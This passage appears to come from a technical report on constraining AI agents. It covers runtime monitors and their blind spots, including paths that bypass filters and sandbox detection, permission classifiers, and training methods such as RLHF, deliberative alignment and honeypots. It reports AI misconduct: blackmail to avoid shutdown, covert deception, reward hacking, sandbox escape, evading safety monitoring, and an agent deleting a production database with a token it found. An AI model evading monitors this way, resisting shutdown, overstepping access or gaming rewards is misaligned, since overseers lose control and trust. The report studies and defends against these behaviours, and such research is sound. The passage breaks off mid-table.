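$$\forall \sigma, \sigma' \in \Pi : \; \text{pub}(\sigma) = \text{pub}(\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{mail}(\sigma) = \text{mail}(\sigma').$$

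A language model may vary its output, so one would instead compare the probabilities of different emails. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave policies of this type their name. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Service-level agreements, such as a promised average response time, are also hyperproperties.

Blocking can even cause a leak. If a filter stops the four o'clock email only when the file lists layoffs, the colleague can learn something about the file from not receiving the email. In practice, a developer can accept the overly strict automaton or ask a language model whether an email appears to contain salary figures. The language model may catch a copied table, but it can't recognize when a meeting time depends on the file.

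### Required actions and edit automata

Other policies require the agent to do something, such as write a log entry after every deletion. Right after a deletion the run violates the policy, but the next action could fix that, so the policy isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either forbid all deletions or allow one without any guarantee that the log entry will follow.

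Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It could hold back the deletion while telling the agent that the deletion had succeeded, then carry out both steps only if the agent writes the log entry.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for renewal properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can decide whether any finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many acceptable partial runs. On such a run, the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some policies that require actions, including the logging rule.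 "Shut down every server you start" is not. An agent that always starts a new server before shutting down the old one obeys this rule, but it always has a server left to shut down, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever.

The technique also requires the monitor to fake a believable result for every action it holds back, which is difficult with agents because they read each result before acting again. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. The monitor also can't insert work that nobody specified in advance. It could add a standard log entry, but if the required action is a careful analysis of the data, the agent has to produce it.

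### Actions the filter never sees

These results all assume that the monitor sees every relevant action. For the two-state automaton, someone has to identify every way of sending a message, including those Schneider describes as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with access to a command line could send one with a mail program, a web request, a git push, or a script it has just written.

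*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and identifies which of them a filter can check, depending on its position. Four positions show the trade-off.

| Position of the filter | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the filter can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway that also handles local tools | 3 | The full request |
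| The agent program's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every file and network operation. A filter there could monitor nearly everything, but only as a stream of low-level events with no user request attached. Five of the paths bypass every filter above the kernel, even when a developer combines those filters. One is a process that keeps running in the background after the command that launched it has finished. Another is a file operation that a tool performs directly inside the agent program.

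Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a language model, and comparing each filter's log with a separate record from the kernel. An action counted as checked if the filter had a chance to decide on it, even if the decision was wrong. A permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes and direct network connections. ActPlane, a filter that works in the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions but missed every tool call because it monitors only certain kernel events. The test covered four of the 15 paths, so the remaining entries are based on reasoning about each design.

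Auto mode has a gap of this sort by design, because it exempts most edits to project files from review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap's effect with AmPermBench, a stress test of 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request came with a precise list of permitted targets, and forbidden targets with similar names sat beside them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 (56%) were unacceptable.

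| | Unacceptable: blocked | Unacceptable: allowed | Acceptable: blocked | Acceptable: allowed | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Most of the unreviewed harm came from the task of deleting stored files. The test environment kept its inventory in a file inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual deletion command, it edited that file to remove entries. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, since the agent used the tool it had. Live systems seldom keep their state in an editable project file, so the share of unreviewed actions (37%) is probably higher in this test than in ordinary work. But many teams keep configuration files that another program applies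 automatically, and editing one of those can be as consequential as running a command.

The classifier also missed 70% of the unacceptable actions that it did review. In branch cleanup, the agent used only git commands, which all went to the classifier, and the classifier allowed 17 of the 22 unacceptable ones. Some misses like these happen because the user never stated what the agent was authorized to change, a cause that *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) isolates. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with the 17% that Anthropic measured, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. Their labels also came from a language model, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. The filter's practical benefit was small in any case, since the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode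 and 29.7% without it.

### Commands whose effects are hidden

A filter may not be able to determine what a command does from its text alone. By convention, *make clean* deletes the files that a build has generated, but the project's Makefile determines what it actually deletes. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, the command deletes a build folder in one project and the source code with its entire history in another.

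Suppose a filter receives identical text for a harmless project and a harmful one, and blocks the command with probability $p$ in both cases. Its false-block rate on the harmless project is $p$, and its miss rate on the harmful one is $1-p$. These rates always add up to 1, so a stricter prompt only exchanges one kind of error for the other. *Shall We Approve?* tested nearly this situation with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. TS-Guard, a model trained to assess agents' actions, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe twins.

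Consequence-aware approval deals with the problem through a trial run. The system, called Caper, works in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, recording file changes, reads of passwords, and attempted connections. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report, usually about one kilobyte, and gives this to a language model along with the user's request.
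4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

This is close to an edit automaton, except that the sandbox produces a real result, so the monitor doesn't have to invent one. Varying what the approving model could read gave these results on the paired tasks:

| What the approving model reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
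|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but left the model too uncertain to approve harmless commands, a problem that observation solved. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, harm on the dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader benchmark in which the harm isn't always hidden, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The SABER result is probably a better guide to everyday use. Both comparisons used other companies' models as agent and classifier, so they test auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

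The approving model must still be capable enough to interpret the report of observed effects. With a weaker model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The timing of the check also matters. The alternative YoloFS shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them, but harm still occurred in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. On SABER, it did slightly worse than no approval (21.2% against 19.7%), in part because undoing file changes cannot retrieve a password the agent has already sent.

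A trial run shows only what happens during that run. A malicious script could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay its damage until later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts in this way. Effects on other machines are also hard to observe. If the agent tried to delete the fourteen server branches, Caper would report an attempted connection to the server. The branches would survive the trial because the network is off, and the report couldn't show the consequences of deleting them.

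### Harms that are not forbidden actions

Even with better visibility, an action filter can't catch harm that can't be defined as a specific action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) suggests reserving runtime filters for rules that are clear-cut, depend on facts visible before the action, and prevent harm that couldn't be corrected afterwards. For an agent that buys supplies, "purchases above €5,000 need human approval" fits these criteria well. Koch instead assigns "the ranking of suppliers should remain fair" to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review, because fairness takes judgment and may show only across many rankings.

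An action filter cannot catch a step the agent skips, because it only checks actions the agent proposes. If a user asks the agent to verify the backups before deleting old branches, and it skips the verification, the omission gives the filter no action to block. A rule like the two-state automaton could refuse the deletion until a verification command has run, but the agent could satisfy that rule by checking only one of fourteen backups.

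It might then report that all the backups are in order. Sending the report is a permitted action, and the user may rely on it when deciding what to delete next. Software could compare the report with the command log and catch a claim about a check that never ran, but it is much harder to establish whether a check that did run was thorough enough. Bad advice poses a similar problem. If the user asks whether the branches are safe to delete and the agent wrongly answers yes, the user carries out the deletion, so a filter on the agent's actions can't block it. A filter on the agent's answers would need access to the right answer to block the bad advice.

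Subtly wrong code may be the hardest problem for an action filter to catch in a coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a login page, and the agent reverses a comparison so that expired passwords still work. The edit is authorized and in the right file, and a trial run would show a small change where the user wanted one. Finding the mistake requires knowing how the login page should behave. Tests and code review are better suited to that than a check on each action, because they cover the finished change and can happen at any time before its release.

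## How training shapes what a model decides, and where that fails

An agent that reliably checks all fourteen backups before deleting anything doesn't need a filter to detect a skipped check. Developers try to train such agents, usually by both rewarding responses that people or other models prefer and teaching the model written principles.

### Reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback takes advantage of this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure into three phases. For the request to clean up old branches, they might look like this:

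1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. The result is the reference model.
2. The reference model produces two responses to the same request. One deletes fourteen branches from the server, and the other asks which branches the user means. A person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which can score any response.
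3. A copy of the reference model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the copy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

To fit the reward model, developers commonly assume that people's choices depend only on the difference in reward. With $h$ for the history and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two responses, the probability that a person prefers $a_1$ is

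$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(h,a_1) - r(h,a_2))}}.$$

If people prefer the question to the deletion in 88% of comparisons, the two rewards differ by about 2.

The reward model is accurate only for responses that resemble the ones people compared. If the algorithm in phase 3 chased high scores without restraint, the agent would drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

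$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(h,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses is from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum using the comparisons alone, without a separate reward model. A language model can also replace the people who compare responses if developers give it a written rubric.

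### Written principles

A model trained only on rewards learns a rule indirectly, from the pattern in thousands of scores. Constitutional training uses written principles more directly. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. A model can draft a response, compare it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. The rewritten responses become training examples. Anthropic also trains on documents that discuss the constitution, written in the style of ordinary pretraining text.

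OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a related method, which trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, apply a version with these steps:

1. Developers collect prompts, some harmless and some harmful, and label each with a category such as violence or privacy violations.
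2. A capable reasoning model, the teacher, receives each prompt together with the policy for its category. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. The developers delete the policy from the prompt and use a reward model to filter out bad examples.
4. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers.
5. They often continue with reinforcement learning.

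The training prompts no longer contain the policy, so the student learns to produce the relevant reasoning without seeing it. Putting the whole policy in the system prompt instead would slow every request, and the model might overlook the passage that applied.

The choice of teacher affects the result in ways that are hard to predict. Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers with six students and found that larger teachers, which gave safer answers themselves, didn't consistently produce safer students. Small teachers also badly damaged their students' general ability. When a 14-billion-parameter student learned from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by roughly half.

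### Training against scheming

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of deliberative alignment on agents. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured it through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

Researchers wrote a short specification that forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and tells the model to report violations and to refuse and escalate when it can't comply. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reasoning models to read the specification and reason about it before acting. Other researchers, working independently, made the tests difficult mostly by using methods and use cases that differed from those in training. The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more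 than 180 environments.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, while deception in the chats, such as claiming to have fixed code that was still broken, fell by a factor of only 2.2. OpenAI cautions that these reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured the two in different ways. Still, the chats resemble real use much more closely than the covert-action tests do, and the trained model remained deceptive in about one in seven chats.

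The trained models may also have behaved better because they recognized the tests. After training, they more often mentioned being evaluated. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in deployment, though OpenAI couldn't say how much. Ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities also made the models more aware of tests.

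### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took extreme measures in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company used training to reduce this behaviour in its own models. They used three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Averaged across the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

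The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the right behaviour. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%, even though the training scenarios were nearly the same as the test.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. In the most successful version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and work openly within established rules. The researchers deleted this instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. They again kept only transcripts in which the model declined the bait, but in these new transcripts it more often discussed its ethical reasons for declining. Training on them lowered the rate to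 about 3%.

| What the training examples showed | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| The model declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| The model declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

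The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts. The reasons are the likeliest explanation, though the extra instruction may have changed other things about the responses too. (The model's private reasoning was off in these examples, so "reasons" here means the explanation it wrote for the user.)

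The advice dataset is stronger evidence that reasons matter, because its examples look much less like the test. The honeypots require the model to act, while in this dataset a user asks for advice on their own dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve a reasonable goal. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude compared each response with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it to match. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

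Training directly on honeypots can also hide misbehavior from developers who test only for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those honeypots.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the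 constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the old chat exercises also helped slightly, although the model never needed the tools.

### What training reaches that a filter doesn't

These experiments show that training can affect behaviour that an action filter would have trouble blocking. Training on the advice dataset nearly eliminated blackmail of an engineer, even though the dataset never mentioned it. A deny rule covers only actions that someone described in advance, and a language-model filter can catch other actions only if it can detect that they are harmful.

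Training can also reduce dishonesty and some omissions. OpenAI's chat test measured false claims similar to an agent's report that it has checked fourteen backups when it has checked one. The definition of a covert action also includes leaving out information that the user needs. There is less evidence on careless omissions, where the agent doesn't think of the check, because anti-scheming training targeted deliberate concealment.

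An agent with better dispositions may never pursue a harmful plan. In one transcript from before the advice training, a model reasons that a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal, so it should use an engineer's affair as leverage. After the training, the model lists blackmail as the first of five options, rejects it as coercion, and accepts the shutdown. A filter would have had to recognize the threat in an outgoing email, and even if it blocked the email, the agent would still have had its goal and could have looked for another way to reach it.

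Training creates no fixed boundary of this sort to defend or rely on. In July 2026, after the progress on blackmail, Anthropic reported four new kinds of agent failure from simulated deployments: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript, and coaching a person who was acting on the agent's behalf.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

The training objective itself shows why good average behaviour comes without a guarantee. Take one history $h$ and write $\pi(a)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to action $a$. Training then tries to maximize

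$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right],$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the best possible distribution, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. The derivative must therefore have the same value, $\lambda$, for every action:

$$r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

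Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the formula that Rafailov and colleagues start from,

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{\,r(h,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(h)$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each action's old probability gets multiplied by an exponential. An exponential is always positive, so an action that was possible before training remains possible afterwards, however low its reward. The derivative shows why. As $\pi(a)$ approaches zero, the logarithm pushes the left-hand side up without limit, so at some point the objective gains more from leaving the bad action a sliver of probability than from removing it.

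The first section's formula for a filtered agent had the same form, except that the filter multiplied each probability by 1 or 0. In that example, the agent began with a 60% chance of deleting server branches, a 30% chance of deleting finished local branches and a 10% chance of asking the user. Blocking the server deletion left local deletion three times as likely as asking. Suppose instead that training gives the three actions rewards of 0, $2\beta$ and $4\beta$, in that order. The multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the new probabilities are about 7%, 27% and 66%. Asking is now the most likely choice, which the filter couldn't achieve, but the agent still deletes server branches in about one of every fourteen runs.

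A larger reward gap helps a lot. Take a bad action with a probability of 10% and a reward $7\beta$ below that of every alternative. Its new probability is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{-7}}{0.1\,e^{-7} + 0.9} \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 0.01%. An agent that faces 1,000 such decisions still has a chance of about 10% of taking the bad action at least once ($1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, if the decisions are independent). Over a million decisions, one would expect about a hundred bad actions.

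Doubling the gap to $14\beta$ would bring the chance of a bad action over a million decisions back to about 9%. Training can therefore, in principle, make a bad action as rare as a developer likes, but the developer still has to check that it has. Even after 30,000 independent tests with no failures, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.01%. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic misalignment tests does not guarantee safety in other situations.

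A developer could drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. The ideal model would then always choose the action with the highest reward, but this would include every action that the reward model overrates. Real language models also compute their output probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. (Software can discard the least likely words when it samples from the model, but it discards them for being unlikely, whether or not they would do harm.)

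The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that training has found the optimum for the history at hand, whereas the objective is an average over the histories in the training data. For a history unlike any of those, the objective sets no target, and the model's behavior depends on how its training generalizes. Claude 4's chat-based safety training left this kind of gap. An attacker can also search for histories in which the bad action is unusually likely, so its probability under attack may be much higher than the average.

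Experiments with small models fit the idea that training reweights old behaviour without erasing it. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request from their trained students. For a large share of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe, so whether the student failed depended partly on chance. They also compared each student with its version from before the safety training. The two versions' word probabilities and internal representations were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from behaviour the student had kept from before the training.

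They used this finding to choose the one of the eight answers whose internal representation differed most from the old model's. With a fixed choice of layer, this lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores on mathematics by about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%. The selection reduced attack success by a similar amount after reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the old behaviour either. The students had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. The measurements are also correlational and don't rule out other sources of unsafe answers.

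### When training rewards the wrong thing

The exponential increases the probability of whatever earns a high reward, including cheating. Agents now do much of their learning in reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with software that scores each attempt. If the software checks only that a program passes its tests, an agent can score well by tampering with the tests. If a model would do this in 0.1% of attempts before training, and cheating earns $7\beta$ more reward than honest work, the same formula gives a probability of cheating after training of about 52%.

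Models can learn to exploit loopholes in their training, which researchers call reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games, each with a different loophole, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a task in which it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what happened when a large model trained on many such loopholes. The company deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real training environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model on simulated cybersecurity tasks based on recent incidents, and on other evaluations. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and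 to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the 80 environments probably caused the difference. Because the experiment concentrated the flaws, it doesn't show how much a few flawed environments would affect a model trained mostly on sound ones. Another language model simulated all the tool results, so the model never attacked working systems. In the same project, Anthropic found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking.

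An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests that how a model generalises from cheating depends partly on how the cheating is presented. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* recounts how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real coding environments. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers described cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but did not pick up the other behaviour. This fits with the honeypot results, where the same conduct had different effects depending on the reasons that came with it.

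Anthropic has found flaws like these in its ordinary training too. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also earning an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws may have contributed to that summer's security incidents. Its preliminary investigation also found biased reasoning by its models in those incidents.

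Later training can weaken a disposition even without loopholes. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the exercises in that stage were aimed at harmlessness, which would be expected to help. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a less lasting improvement in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Training on documents and example conversations made the model lie less on the factual questions in an honesty benchmark called MASK, but its rate of lying returned almost to its original level after further reinforcement learning based on a constitution.

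### Harmful lessons in harmless-looking data

Developers screen training data for harmful content, but a model can pick up bad behaviour from examples that don't look harmful. Researchers first noticed what they call emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, and the models became misaligned in unrelated areas. Later work produced it from collections of individually harmless biographical facts.

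In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training examples that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor as often as it needed to. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the bad behaviour inside fiction and role-play.

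The monitor is also a filter, although it checks training examples instead of an agent's actions, and the experiment shows that it misses some examples that it should catch. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could query the monitor while looking for its weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data has this effect. Anthropic also says that screening is only one of its defences. The result is more worrying for anyone who trains on data from a potentially hostile source. It also complicates Kutasov and colleagues' success with stories about well-behaved AIs, because fiction can apparently make a model's behaviour better or worse, and a monitor may not be able to tell which.

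### Inspecting and correcting a disposition

As with a language-model classifier, developers can't read an agent's dispositions from its weights, so they rely on tests and on the agent's written reasoning. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't shown misalignment as severe as its incidents that summer revealed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

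A model can do well on a test because it has good dispositions or because it has worked out what the test rewards, and the score would be the same either way. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned about the grader's wishes without any special prompt. Written reasoning can help show why a model scored well, provided that training hasn't shaped the reasoning to look good. Anthropic discovered in spring 2026 that some of its training runs had accidentally shaped reasoning in this way, and it changed its systems to make a repeat less likely. Training against a filter's verdicts carries a similar risk.

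Correcting a disposition usually takes longer than correcting a rule. An administrator can add a deny rule in minutes, and it applies to the next command. A developer who wants to change the weights has to prepare data, train, test for side effects and release a new model.

However, the training itself may be getting much faster. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches and closed 65% of the model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The best approach used just over 2,000 training examples, which made it about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's normal procedure. But those figures are test scores, and the honeypot experiments show that training can improve a test score without much effect on behaviour elsewhere.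 A developer would still need time to check that the new disposition holds in situations the tests don't cover.

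## Steering an agent's reasoning while it works

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads before it acts. With access to the model's internals, the operator can also change how it processes that text. The usual methods are giving the model written instructions, requiring it to reason about rules, placing warnings beside suspicious text, and editing its activations directly.

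### Instructions in the prompt

Standing instructions in the system prompt can have a large effect. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 tasks that tended to lead it to violate a written policy, with and without that policy in its prompt. It also tested separate guard models, which this report classes as action filters.

| | Violations, guard's training domains | Violations, other domains |
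|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, an existing guard | 32.5% | 28.3% |
| Guard trained by the researchers | 8.2% | 7.9% |

Much of the drop from 98% comes from informing the agent, since it can hardly follow a policy it has never read. The remaining violation rate of 13% to 15% is a better measure of how reliably the agent follows a policy it has read. At that rate, an agent that met one such situation a day would commit about one violation a week. The comparison with the guards is rough because the guards judged a fixed set of proposals, while the agent could revise its own.

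*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests and recommends a hard mechanism wherever one is available. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that a prompt cannot stop an agent that chooses a forbidden action.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

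SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes an agent assigned a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a fix instead of asking Jer Crane, the company's founder. It found an API token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that happened to hold the live data.

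When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a system rule that, according to the accountancy body ICAEW, began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. The agent had called a cloud provider rather than run a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply, although its purpose plainly did. The agent still wrote that it had violated every one of its principles.

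That confession is weak evidence about the cause. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself, and a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced the command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane also held Railway responsible, because its interface wiped the backups along with the database. Many people online blamed Crane himself, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. The loss was temporary, according to Wicho (2026) in *Cruce de cables*.

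Whatever the agent's reasoning was, its instructions didn't prevent the call. A token without permission to delete volumes would have.

An agent can also break an instruction without realizing it. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts a developer's story about Claude Code from that September. He had told it to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to his working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. A more strongly worded instruction probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent was mistaken about where the folders led.

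### Phrasing a boundary

In August 2026, Anthropic advised outside organizations that test its unreleased models to state the scope of the exercise in every prompt, including the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It also recommended phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The advice followed incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that when the models later saw evidence of a real network, they may have interpreted it to fit their belief that they were in a simulation. The false statement about internet access may have encouraged this. An instruction to stay off the internet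 would have applied whether or not the connection worked.

The same problem could arise with the server branches. If the prompt states that they are protected but the protection is off, the agent might try to delete one, believing it can do no harm. The instruction "Don't delete branches on the server" applies whether or not the protection is on. Anthropic didn't compare the two phrasings experimentally, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but the change takes almost no effort.

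### Reasoning about rules before each action

A prompt can also require the agent to check its plans against the rules. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, propose a procedure they call the Pre-Action Governance Reasoning Loop. Before every consequential action, the agent works through four stages:

1. It identifies the action it intends to take.
2. It retrieves the applicable rules. Some cover every agent, while others cover one workflow, one agent's role or a temporary situation such as an emergency. If rules conflict, the more general one wins.
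3. It reasons in writing about whether the action complies.
4. It proceeds, revises the action and starts again, or suspends the action and refers it to a person. It should refer anything irreversible, anything it can't make compliant, and any case where it remains unsure.

The rules sit on a separate server. Ordinary software selects the relevant ones and adds them to the system prompt, together with an instruction to go through the loop. To change the rules, an operator only has to edit the text, whereas deliberative alignment trains a model to recall its policy without seeing it, so changing that policy means more training. Most of the rules come with a reason, because Bandara and colleagues expect an agent to apply a rule more sensibly if its purpose is clear.

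They tested the loop on Flowr, a system of four agents that manages supplies for supermarket chains. They used seven rules and four scenarios, and ran each scenario ten times with different phrasing.

| Intended action | Right decision | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
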